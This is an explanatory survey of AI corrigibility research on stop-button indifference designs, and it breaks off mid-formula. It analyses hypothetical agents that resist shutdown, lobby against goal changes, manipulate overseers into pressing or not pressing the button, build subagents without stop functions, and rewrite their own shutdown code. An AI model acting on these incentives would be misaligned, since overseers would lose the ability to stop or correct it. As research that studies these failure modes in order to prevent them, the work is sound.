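# Successor agents, subagents and indirect manipulation in AI systems designed to be indifferent to their stop button

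## What is an indifference design, and what does it guarantee?

An indifference design is a way of building an AI agent so that it neither gains nor loses when someone presses its stop button. It is one answer to the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that stops on command and doesn't try to prevent or cause the command. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the first such design, and a small, mostly mathematical literature builds on it.

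That literature deals mainly with an idealised agent called an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each available action. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

### Why an agent would resist its stop button

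An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the example of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. If someone switches it off, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to make shutdown less likely. Writing a shutdown routine into its code doesn't solve the problem, because its goal is still to make paperclips. If the agent could edit its own code, it would work out that the routine leads to fewer paperclips and delete it.

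Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how widely this reasoning applies, arguing that an agent may have several goals and that staying switched on can serve one while damaging another. An agent that also gives weight to human welfare might do better by stopping, especially where carrying on would lead to catastrophe. Predicting that most advanced agents would resist shutdown therefore requires assumptions about what their goals are and how much weight each one has. This is a fair objection to the general prediction, but it does less to remove the design problem, since a stop button exists for the case where the programmers got the goals wrong.

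Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the difficulty more precise. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its button alone, act to prevent a press, or act to cause one. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably act to cause it. So an agent that leaves the button alone must have no preference either way, and an indifference design is meant to produce this lack of preference.

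### The five requirements

The standard statement of the problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it, and they study the stop button as a small, formal case of correction, with no plan to fit real agents with one. Their utility function for such an agent has to meet five requirements:

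1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is a separate agent or automated process that runs alongside the original; a successor replaces it.)
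5. In all other respects, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The ban on causing a press matters because an agent with a strong reason to bring about its own shutdown, but no access to the button, could do deliberate harm until its overseers pressed it. Thorstad drops this requirement from his version of the problem, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Most technical work keeps it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) both restate the list and start from it.

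Soares and colleagues want a utility function that gives the agent no reason to do things like deceive its programmers or block the button. They reject adding penalties for such behavior, because an agent that still has a reason to mislead its programmers also has a reason to search for kinds of deception that the penalties don't cover. They argue that nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail.

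### The compensation term

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. It then makes an observation, which includes whether the overseers have pressed the button. Finally, it takes a second action, a₂. The programmers supply two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, describes the job they want done and may contain mistakes. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards stopping safely.

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to apply U_N if the button isn't pressed and U_S if it is. Whether this works depends on how large the utilities are. Suppose an agent runs a workshop and has three possible first actions. It can just work, which yields 100 units of normal utility if no press comes and leaves a 50% chance of a press. It can put some of its effort into persuading the overseers not to press, which cuts the yield to 90 and the chance of a press to 10%. Or it can put the same effort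 into provoking them to press, which also cuts the yield to 90 but raises the chance to 90%. After a press, shutting down properly yields a fixed amount of shutdown utility, and carrying on yields zero.

| First action | Normal utility if no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility, shutdown worth 10 | Expected utility, shutdown worth 200 | Expected utility with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
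| Work | 100 | 50% | 55 | 150 | 100 |
| Dissuade the overseers | 90 | 10% | 82 | 101 | 90 |
| Provoke the overseers | 90 | 90% | 18 | 189 | 90 |

The agent's best action is to talk the overseers out of pressing the button when shutdown is worth 10, and to provoke them into pressing it when shutdown is worth 200. Soares and colleagues prove the general pattern in their Theorems 1 and 2. Whenever an agent can change the chance of a press by giving up some progress on its normal goal, it will do so to prevent the press if the value of shutdown is low enough, and to cause the press if the value is high enough.

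In a case this simple, a well-chosen constant is enough. If shutdown is worth exactly 100, the most that the normal goal can yield, working is again the better option. But the right constant changes with the agent's prospects, so the correction has to adjust to what the agent does. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now expects far more from its normal goal, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.

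Utility indifference, the method that Soares and colleagues adapt from Armstrong, therefore adds a compensation term f to shutdown utility, and f depends on the first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

E is the expected value given the condition after the bar. The first part compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses if the button is pressed, and the second subtracts the shutdown utility it expects to gain. If shutdown is worth 10 and the agent works, f is 100 − 10 = 90. A press followed by a proper shutdown is then worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as no press. If the agent spends effort on making the overseers more or less likely to press the button, f is 90 − 10 = 80, and both cases are worth 90. The chance of a press no longer affects the total, and working is better, by 100 to 90. If shutdown were worth 200 instead, f would be −100 for working and −110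 for the other two actions, and the totals would be the same.

The agent can compute f even though its definition looks circular. The value of f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility function, which contains f. But f does not vary with the second action, a₂, so it adds the same amount to the agent's utility whichever a₂ the agent chooses. The agent can therefore work out its best response to a press first and then compute f.

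### What the theorems establish

Under this construction, an agent that observes a button press chooses its second action exactly as an agent with only the shutdown utility would (Theorem 3). In the workshop, if the agent has worked and the button is then pressed, shutting down is worth 10 + 90 and carrying on is worth 0 + 90, so the agent shuts down.

By Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions a₁ only by E[U_N | no press; a₁]. The expected utility of a₁ reduces to this quantity because the press and no-press cases have equal expected value. The agent therefore will not give up any normal utility merely to make a press more or less likely.

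Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Before making its observation, the agent acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and believes that no press will come. If none comes, it continues to pursue the normal goal. The design changes only what the agent values, so its beliefs stay accurate and it may know that a press is likely.

The design meets two of the five requirements, since the agent shuts down after a press and, on a suitable reading, pursues its normal goal otherwise. It also removes the kind of manipulation in the table, where the agent gives up utility to shift the odds. Soares and colleagues do not conclude that it meets the two requirements on preventing and causing a press, because the condition "given no press" in the formula opens a different route to manipulation. The design fails the requirement on subagents and successors, because by Theorem 6 the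 agent would not give up even the smallest amount of utility to make sure that the machines it builds can be stopped.

The guarantees also assume that the agent computes its expectations exactly and faces a single press at a known moment. With more steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of actions and observations. The programmers must also already have a good U_S, an assumption that Soares and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of the heavy machinery at once, but an orderly dismantling could keep parts of the agent running for days.

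### How the method developed

Armstrong's 2010 report imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI with a stake in the outcome would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes to tie the explosion to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, which sets off the charge with very high probability, and then to adjust the AI's utility so that X makes no difference to it. The adjustment groups possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, it changes the utility of each world with an explosion by subtracting the average utility of the worlds with an explosion and adding the average utility of the worlds without one. Armstrong proves that the AI then makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of an explosion.

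The method is appealing largely because programmers can use it without understanding the original utility function. They only need to be able to identify X and edit the function. According to Arbital, the report contained the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem but did not solve it.

Armstrong next turned from destroying an agent to changing its goal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why an agent that is still learning its values may avoid being taught them. In his example, an agent gives equal weight to two theories of what is right, one favouring cakes and the other deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it foresees that its programmers would answer "cake" if asked. Asking would lead it to bake one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, worth half of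 3, or 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

Armstrong's remedy uses the same subtraction and addition. When a signal changes the agent's goal from u to v, its utility becomes v, minus the value of v it expected given the change, plus the value of u it would have expected if the signal had not got through. He concludes in Theorem 4.1 that the agent fully pursues u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the switch. He prefers this to giving the agent a false belief that nobody will ever press the button, because such a belief is hard to define and false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. One drawback he lists is that the agent has no reason to protect the button and may take it apart for raw materials. Another is that it will sacrifice anything of value under its future goal for a tiny gain under its present one.

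Agents that learn by trial and error can also learn to avoid interruption, even if nobody programmed them to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot loses reward on those trips and may learn to stay indoors. The paper's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own behaviour. The test is whether the robot still learns to act as if no more interruptions will come.

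Whether interruptions bias what an agent learns depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, rates each situation by the best action available next, so a forced stop does not lower the rating. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Sarsa, a close relative, rates situations by the action that actually followed, so interruptions do affect its ratings, but a small change to the rule fixes this. The guarantee holds only in the long run, as any bias from interruptions fades, and it covers agents that do not modify themselves.

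Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, group the techniques by purpose. Some make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence the event, some make the agent behave as if an event could never happen, and some let the agent move smoothly from one goal to another. In their main example, a robot hands out "over 18" wristbands at a concert and later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them. If the robot adds the two rewards, it does best by giving everyone a wristband, which yields an expected reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for assessing ages honestly. A corrective reward at the transition between the two tasks, with the same form as f, cancels the gain from the extra wristbands. The robot then judges ages by appearance as well as it can, and still serves drinks to anyone with a wristband.

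Later proofs have confirmed the core of these results. In *Human Control*, a review of the field, Carey and Everitt (2023) report that indifference methods remove the agent's incentive to control the instruction it receives. They add that the agent still has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, to ensure that its overseers give the right instruction, or to avoid building subagents that ignore their instructions. A variant called causal indifference, in which the agent prepares both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, is meant to solve part of this problem.

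### Counterfactual planning

Another way to produce the same behaviour is to keep the utility function and change the world in which the agent plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from the planning world, a model that its software builds to compare options. An ordinary planner makes this model as accurate as it can, but a counterfactual planner deliberately makes it inaccurate in a chosen way. At every time step, the agent updates its predictions from its observations, builds a planning world that starts from the present situation but contains the chosen inaccuracy, finds the best course of action there, and takes the first action of that course in the learning world.

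Holtman's agent with safety interlocks applies this to a stop button. In the learning world, the agent has two modes, "go" and "stop", and once it enters stop mode it takes no further action. It switches from go to stop when someone presses the button, a set running time expires, or the utility it expects to achieve in its planning world exceeds a ceiling. Holtman includes the ceiling because a sudden jump in expected utility would suggest that the agent's power is growing faster than its overseers can follow.

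The planning world contains none of these interlocks. The people in it can press the button, but the press has no effect, and the imagined agent keeps working. A plan that uses resources to guard the button therefore scores no higher. The real agent copies its actions from the plan, so it does not guard the button either. It stops because a rule outside the planner switches its mode. The design needs no compensation term, and nobody has to assign a value to shutdown.

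The same device handles changes of goal. Holtman describes an agent whose overseers can send it a new reward function through an input terminal. Suppose one action makes ten paperclips, while another types in a new function that gives an enormous reward at every step. A planner whose planning world matches the real one chooses to type in the new function, and would be willing to fight anyone who kept it from the terminal. Holtman's counterfactual version scores every future step in the planning world by the current reward function. Typing in a new one then adds nothing to the score, so the agent makes paperclips.

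According to Holtman, this input-terminal agent behaves exactly like one he built in 2020 with a balancing term in Armstrong's style, but its indifference is easier to see. The earlier agent needed dense proofs, while a diagram of the new agent's planning world shows that no path leads from the agent's actions through the future terminal signal to its reward. Holtman's definition of indifference expresses the same idea, requiring that the agent's expected utility in the planning world stay the same whatever process sets the future signal. He claims to remove only the direct incentive to interfere, so an agent may still find some other use for the button or the people near it.

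### The car factory

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) presents the earlier agent and a set of small simulations. In the first, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Its initial goal gives 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, the people in the simulation, now worried about global warming, replace this goal with one that takes away 2 points for each petrol car and still gives 1 for each electric car.

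At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use what is left to lobby against the change. One round of lobbying delays the change by L steps, where L is the agent's lobbying power. The agent has an incentive to lobby because it loses 2 points per round by building one fewer petrol car, while each step of delay lets it earn 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones.

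Holtman compared an indifferent agent, which has the balancing term, with a baseline agent that lacks it, at eight levels of lobbying power from 0 to 5. The baseline agent lobbied at every level above zero, and at the two highest levels it put off the change of goal for good. The indifferent agent never lobbied, and at all eight levels it built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the new goal, and built electric cars from then on.

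Both agents know exactly how their world works and follow the best possible policy, so the simulation illustrates the mathematics more than it tests it. The result also doesn't carry over to a second toy world, where the people have another way to respond and Holtman's indifferent agent sometimes lobbies.

A variant of the factory shows a drawback of the design, which is that the agent can waste production on equipment it will soon stop using. At one time step, the agent may halt production to build extra petrol-car equipment, which raises later output from ten petrol cars a step to sixteen. Holtman varied the step at which this opportunity came. The baseline agent invested only when it could at least make up the lost production before the change of goal, allowing for any delay it could gain by lobbying. The indifferent agent invested whenever the opportunity came before the change. This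 made sense at step 3, when three steps remained in which to use the equipment. At step 5, it gave up ten cars to gain six, and at step 6 it gave up ten cars for equipment it never used, because the change came immediately afterwards.

The agent's world model correctly predicted that change, but the agent invested anyway because, as in Theorem 5, it chooses its actions as if its present goal will last for ever. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government office that keeps granting solar-panel subsidies under the old rules until the new ones take effect, even when the staff know the grants are failing. He regards this blindness as part of how the design works, because a planner that ignores a coming change has no reason to lobby against it.

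Because the indifferent agent doesn't plan for a change of goal, it can also end up unfit for its next one. In another variant, the machinery for electric cars breaks beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent pauses production at step 3 to maintain it. The baseline agent does the maintenance. The indifferent agent, still working towards petrol cars at step 3, skips it, builds electric cars for three steps after the change, and then produces nothing for the rest of the run. Holtman's remedy is to add a penalty for neglected maintenance to the original goal, which works if the designers foresee what a later goal will need.

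## Would an indifferent agent build subagents that ignore the stop button?

In Holtman's car factory, the indifferent agent skipped maintenance on machinery that it would need only after a change of goal. A stop function in a subagent is similar, because it matters only once someone has pressed the button. An indifferent agent won't give up anything to make its subagents stoppable, though it doesn't set out to escape control through them. Whether they stop therefore depends on whether a stop function takes no extra resources to include or is useful for something else.

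### The heavy machinery

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the stop button, but this would take time and computing power that it could spend on the building.

In the simplest version of the model, the shutdown utility U_S depends only on whether the agent switches itself off after the button is pressed, so it can't represent the problem of subagents that keep running. In a fuller version, U_S also depends on the agent's first action, so the programmers can penalise the agent for having built such machines.

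Suppose the programmers make this penalty enormous. Software without a stop function yields 100 units of normal utility if nobody presses the button. If someone does press it, the machines keep running unsupervised, which yields −1,000,000 units of shutdown utility. Software with a stop function yields 99.9 units of normal utility without a press, because the extra work slightly delays the building, and 0 units of shutdown utility with one.

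An agent without a compensation term, which simply applied U_N before a press and U_S after it, would include the stop function if it put the chance of a press above about one in ten million. Saving 0.1 units isn't worth a larger risk than that of losing a million. The compensation term f, which is the expected normal utility without a press minus the expected shutdown utility after one, changes the result:

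| Software | U_N if no press | U_S after a press | f | Total if no press | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop function | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop function | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Without a stop function, f is 100 − (−1,000,000), or 1,000,100. Adding this to the −1,000,000 that follows a press gives 100, the same as if nobody had pressed the button. With a stop function, the outcome is worth 99.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent compares 100 with 99.9 whether the chance of a press is 1% or 99%, so it leaves the stop function out. Raising the penalty to a billion would make no difference, because f would rise by the same amount.

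Theorem 6 is the general form of this result. For any first action a, let v_N(a) be the normal utility the agent expects if no press comes, and v_S(a) the shutdown utility it expects if one does. Now take two actions, a and b. Action a is better than b by some amount ε on v_N, and worse by some amount δ on v_S. The proof takes three steps:

1. If no press comes, the agent expects v_N(a) from action a.
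2. If a press comes, it expects v_S(a) + f(a). Since f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a), this also equals v_N(a).
3. The expected utility of a is therefore v_N(a), whatever the chance of a press. The same holds for b, so a is better by exactly ε.

The damage δ has dropped out, so the agent prefers a no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

The minus sign in the compensation term f causes the problem. It removes the agent's reason to get the button pressed, but it also turns any harm in the shutdown case into extra compensation. The Arbital article on utility indifference warns in general to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", and concludes that the agent behaves as if the normal goal were its whole utility function.

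The agent itself still obeys the button, as Theorem 3 guarantees. After the button is pressed, it would halt the machines if it could, but the software it wrote earlier gives it no way to.

Carey and Everitt represent this difference by separating the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which happens only when the agent and all its subagents have stopped. They prove that utility indifference produces shutdown on request under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent must still be able to obey after any first action that is best for its normal goal. The machinery example violates this condition, so their guarantee doesn't cover it.

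### When would the agent include a stop function?

Theorem 6 applies when a stop function has a cost, however small. This is probably the usual case, since someone has to design the function, test it and keep it working. Soares and colleagues also count the opportunity cost of the agent's time and computing power.

If a stop function costs nothing, the software is worth 100 with or without it, so the agent is indifferent between the two versions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, an earlier paper by Holtman, found this indifference in a simulation where an agent could build a stoppable or an unstoppable assembly line at the same price. When the agent is indifferent, the overseers have to rely on how it breaks ties.

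The agent does include a stop function if the function serves its normal goal. Suppose that being able to halt the machines quickly is worth 0.5 units because it prevents accidents that would delay the building. The software is then worth 100.4 units with a stop function and 100 without one. None of that gain comes from the possibility that the overseers will press the button.

The design also removes one good reason for making subagents stoppable. Soares and colleagues mention that an agent might put extra effort into making a subagent corrigible to help convince its programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. This would make them less likely to press the button, which benefits an ordinary agent that wants to keep running but not an indifferent one.

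The same three cases arise for the stop button itself. In another simulation from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the indifferent agent could press or disable its button at one time step, and Holtman varied how doing so affected car production in that step. When interfering with the button cut production by 1%, the agent left it alone. When production stayed the same, the agent had no preference between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it. When production rose by 1%, the agent would either press the button or disable it.

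Holtman advises building the agent and its button so that interfering with the button takes substantial physical resources, which he thinks is usually not very difficult. An agent that avoids unnecessary work will then leave the button alone. Subagents are a harder case because giving them a stop function is itself extra work, so the same agent will leave it out.

### The conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements

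Soares and colleagues think the failure follows from requiring the agent to behave normally before the button is pressed. By Theorem 5, the agent then acts exactly like one with only the normal goal. Such an agent takes whichever action scores higher under U_N, even if the gain is tiny and the action would be disastrous under U_S. It would no longer be acting this way if it gave up 0.1 units for a stop function. The fourth requirement, on subagents and successors, therefore conflicts with this strict reading of the fifth whenever making them stoppable lowers the score under U_N.

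The fifth requirement can be read more loosely, because it begins with "otherwise" and so can be taken as secondary to the other four. Whatever the agent gives up to make subagents stoppable could then count as part of meeting the fourth requirement. But the designers would have to decide how much the agent should be willing to give up, which Soares and colleagues leave open. They reject the answer "at all costs", because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

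An agent without a compensation term will give up some normal utility to make its machines stoppable. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that people will press the button, it will give up roughly 10,000 units for a stop function that avoids a loss of a million. But the same agent has a strong motive to interfere with the button. If its machines were already running without a stop function, it would go to similar lengths to keep people from pressing the button. The compensation term removes both this motive and the agent's willingness to give up utility for a stop function.

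Soares and colleagues expect the subagent problem to be harder to fix than the manipulation that arises from the condition "given no press". They suggest that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the manipulation, but compensating the agent for shutdown utility that it destroys seems to them central to how the balancing works. They add that Armstrong's version of the method avoids the subagent failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

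### The same gap in counterfactual planning

Counterfactual planning leads to much the same behaviour, although Theorem 6 doesn't apply to it directly because it has no compensation term. Holtman's agent with safety interlocks looks for the plan that scores best in its planning world, where pressing the stop button doesn't stop the agent. The agent never shuts down in that world, so the score leaves out any harm that machines could do after its shutdown. Software without a stop function scores 100 and software with one scores at most 99.9, so the real agent follows the plan that leaves the stop function out.

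Holtman's design could give the agent a much stronger reason to leave out a stop function than utility indifference does. An agent with a compensation term plans as if no press will come, so the only downside of a stop function is the effort of building it. In Holtman's planning world, people can still press the button, although this has no effect on the main agent. If the machines have their own connection to the button and the planning world models them accurately, a press will halt them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a press that halts the machines and halves the project's yield. The stop function then lowers the expected yield by about 5 units, on top of the 0.1 for building it. Holtman doesn't discuss this effect, but it seems to follow from his construction.

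Holtman himself concludes that subagents are unlikely to contain copies of the agent's interlocks, because the agent builds subagents to improve its score in the planning world. He raises this when discussing runaway self-improvement. Even if designers protect an agent's processor so well that the agent can't upgrade itself, it could still build a second agent with a more powerful reasoning system.

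The interlock that stops the agent when its expected utility exceeds a ceiling gives partial protection, because that expected utility includes what subagents would contribute. If the agent's plans for a subagent push expected utility over the ceiling, the interlock can stop the agent before it finishes building the subagent. But if expected utility exceeds the ceiling only after the subagent has started, the interlock stops the main agent and the subagent keeps running.

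In 2021, Holtman described the general problem of stopping subagents in an emergency as unsolved. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

### Avoiding the button state

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a related weakness in a simpler form of indifference. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to serve a person's goals without fully knowing them, and learns about them from what the person does. Carey studied what happens when the programmers have made a mistake in the system.

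In Carey's games, the system has the correct reward function 90% of the time and one with a sign error 10% of the time. The person's preferences also vary at random, and for half of the possible preferences the faulty system causes a loss of 50. If nobody can stop it, this happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's average result by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in any game, so the average result is negative whatever the person does.

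The system can shut down only in certain situations, which Carey calls button states. Carey assumes that a built-in rule makes it shut down if told to in one of these states. Under what Carey describes as a very naive reading of utility indifference, shutting down in a button state earns the system as much as it would have expected to earn by continuing, so it loses nothing by shutting down there.

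However, the system can also take a route that avoids the button state. If this route is slightly worse for the system, it goes to the button state and accepts shutdown. The person can then average 0.9, getting 1 when the system works properly and 0 when it is faulty and the person shuts it down. If the route is slightly better for the system, the faulty version takes it, and no strategy gives the person a positive average. Carey thinks a slight gain is just as realistic as a slight loss, since the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

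The same game can describe a system able to remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. Carey argues that, on this reading, the game shows that naive indifference also fails to preserve shutdown behaviour in subagents. As in Theorem 6, a trivial difference in the system's own reward decides the outcome, and the person's loss of 50 doesn't affect it. Carey designed the games as counterexamples, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it would be.

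Carey also considers a fuller form of compensation, in which shutting down earns as much as avoiding shutdown. If the system is always exactly indifferent, its preferences often don't determine what it will do. The person could break ties, but the system would then defer to the person in every button state and whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. Carey points out that this defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

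### Would the agent keep control of its subagents anyway?

The main reply to these arguments is that a capable agent would usually want stoppable subagents for its own purposes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* argues that an agent in an unpredictable world can't be sure which subgoals it will pursue later. A subagent it can stop and redirect is therefore worth more to it than one it can't, even if the controls take extra resources to build.

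In the machinery example, suppose the building plans have a 1% chance of changing halfway through, and that machines without a stop function would then waste 20 units. The stop function saves 0.2 units on average and uses 0.1, so the agent includes it. If the chance of a change is only 0.4%, the expected saving is 0.08 units and the agent leaves the stop function out. So the reply is most convincing for long projects in which plans often change, and less so for routine work or for subagents that take many resources to control.

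Holtman expects this but doesn't prove it. He claims that his agents meet all five requirements, but for the fourth he assumes that the agent's ordinary interest in control will be enough. A year later, he wrote that the mathematical problem of defining and proving safety properties for subagents was "still largely open". One obstacle is that a model with subagents has to represent many agents acting in the same world.

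He also noted that creating an unstoppable subagent can be a winning move in some competitive situations. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and if one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Similarly, an agent could gain an advantage if its rivals know it can't call off its subagent.

In another example from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, this time without rivals, the agent running the car factory creates a subagent that makes only petrol engines. After the button press, the new goal penalises finished petrol cars but not engines. None of the agents Holtman had simulated up to that point has any incentive to give the engine maker a stop function, including those that avoided building unstoppable car assembly lines.

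Holtman offers the argument from uncertain subgoals as one answer to this case. But an indifferent agent plans as if its present goal will last forever, so the possibility that its overseers will change that goal gives it no reason to stay flexible. It has reason to keep the ability to stop the engine maker only if its present goal might call for fewer engines, for example because demand for cars could fall. The agent therefore has the least reason to keep this control when the business is stable and only the overseers want to end it, which is when they need the control most.

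Even where the reply works, it puts the parent agent in control, and the overseers have control only if the parent passes on their command. In Holtman's simulated factory, the main agent sends a subagent its stop signal. With utility indifference this can be enough, because the agent pursues U_S after the button is pressed and will send the signal if U_S penalises machines that keep running. It won't be enough if the agent has lost contact with the machines, or if U_S doesn't cover them, just as it doesn't cover the engine maker.

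In the basic counterfactual planning design, Holtman's agent takes no further action once it enters stop mode, so it never passes on the stop command, and a subagent that obeys only its parent keeps working. Holtman mentions that a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead. That procedure would have to include stopping the subagents, and the agent would need to have built them so that they could receive the command.

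The overseers would not have to depend on the parent if they had their own switch for the machines. An agent with a compensation term has no reason to spend resources on one, since its own controls already do everything its normal goal requires. It may also have a reason to refuse one, because f applies only after the main button is pressed. If the overseers halted the machines with a separate switch and left the main button alone, the agent would lose normal utility and receive no compensation. If it expected them to use the switch in ways that slowed its work, it would leave the switch out even if installing it took no resources.

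## Does an indifference design survive when the agent rewrites itself?

An agent that builds machines without a stop function still stops itself when someone presses the button, but only as long as it keeps the code that makes it stop. A capable agent may be able to rewrite that code. Soares and colleagues also apply Theorem 6 to this case, to argue that the agent will give up nothing to keep its shutdown behaviour. A rewrite that speeds up its work a little and happens to delete the shutdown code would therefore count as an improvement.

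Holtman disputes this in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), arguing that the conclusion comes partly from a model in which nothing can change the agent's goal. He offers a different model and compensation term, which together give the agent an incentive to keep its shutdown behaviour. However, this incentive has a drawback and doesn't extend to subagents.

### Reward functions inside and outside the world

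In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent always chooses its second action by maximising the same utility function, whatever it did first. The function isn't an object in the world, so the agent can't edit, damage or lose it. Holtman calls such a function "Platonic". Even a superintelligent agent would devote no resources to protecting a Platonic goal, because nothing threatens it. So we can't use the model to learn whether an agent would protect a goal it could lose. The model can represent the loss of shutdown behaviour only indirectly, as a first action that leads to a low score on U_S.

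In Holtman's model, the agent has a reward function that scores each time step, and it adds up the scores while giving later steps less weight. The state of the world consists of r, the reward function stored in the agent's computing core, and x, which is everything else, including the people, the button and any subagents. An action can change r as well as x, and at every step the agent acts on whichever reward function is then in its core.

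When this agent considers a change to r, it predicts that its future self will act on the new function, but it scores those future actions with its current one. For example, an agent that now values petrol cars more than electric cars will count an edit that would make it build electric cars tomorrow as a loss.

### When would an agent rewrite its own goal?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already studied this way of judging the future in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agents have more power over themselves than any real system has. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also chooses, without giving anything up, its utility function or its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) for the next step. How the agent uses this power depends on how it evaluates the future.

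A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then, so it does best by installing a function that gives everything the highest score (Theorem 14). In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and types in a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. The agent then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only remaining goal is to survive.

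An "ignorant" agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts its own actions as if its current policy would stay the same whatever it did to itself. It is indifferent between damaging itself and leaving itself alone (Theorem 15), so it may harm itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent, like Holtman's, evaluates outcomes with its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its behaviour. Theorem 16 states that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. In the proof, an agent acting optimally considers a new policy that would respond badly to some possible observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected score and the agent rejects it. Its next version is therefore optimal too,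 and the same argument applies again. For example, a realistic chess agent leaves its utility function alone because a future self that was content with any move would win fewer games.

Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly raises its expected value. Everitt and colleagues strengthen a later version of that result by dropping this condition. They show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and such a penalty would be hard to apply without also discouraging useful changes.

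The theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it. It does not cover changes made by people or other machines. It also does not cover tampering with inputs, so the realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The same reasoning leads the agent to protect a faulty goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. An indifference design avoids part of this problem by putting the normal goal and the shutdown goal into one reward function, R, so that pressing the button switches the agent from the normal goal to the shutdown goal without changing R. But if the programmers later found a mistake in the shutdown goal, they would have to edit R, and the agent would have a reason to resist.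 Holtman suggests writing a shutdown goal that makes the agent quickly accept authorised updates to its normal goal. The programmers could then put any detailed stopping instructions into the update.

### Why the agent protects its own shutdown goal but not its subagents'

Theorem 16 doesn't establish what happens to the shutdown part of R. A realistic agent rejects changes that lower its expected score, but the compensation term may make up for the loss of the shutdown goal, depending on what that term subtracts. If compensation rises by as much as the loss, as in Theorem 6, the agent can rewrite itself to ignore the button without lowering its expected score.

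Write V(A; B, x) for the total reward, scored with function A, that an agent with function B in its core would earn from state x onwards. Let R'_N be the normal reward function and R_S the shutdown reward function. (The prime marks an optional extra term, which plays no part here.) When someone presses the button, the agent in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* receives

f_c(x) = V(R'_N; R'_N, x) − V(R_S; R_S, x)

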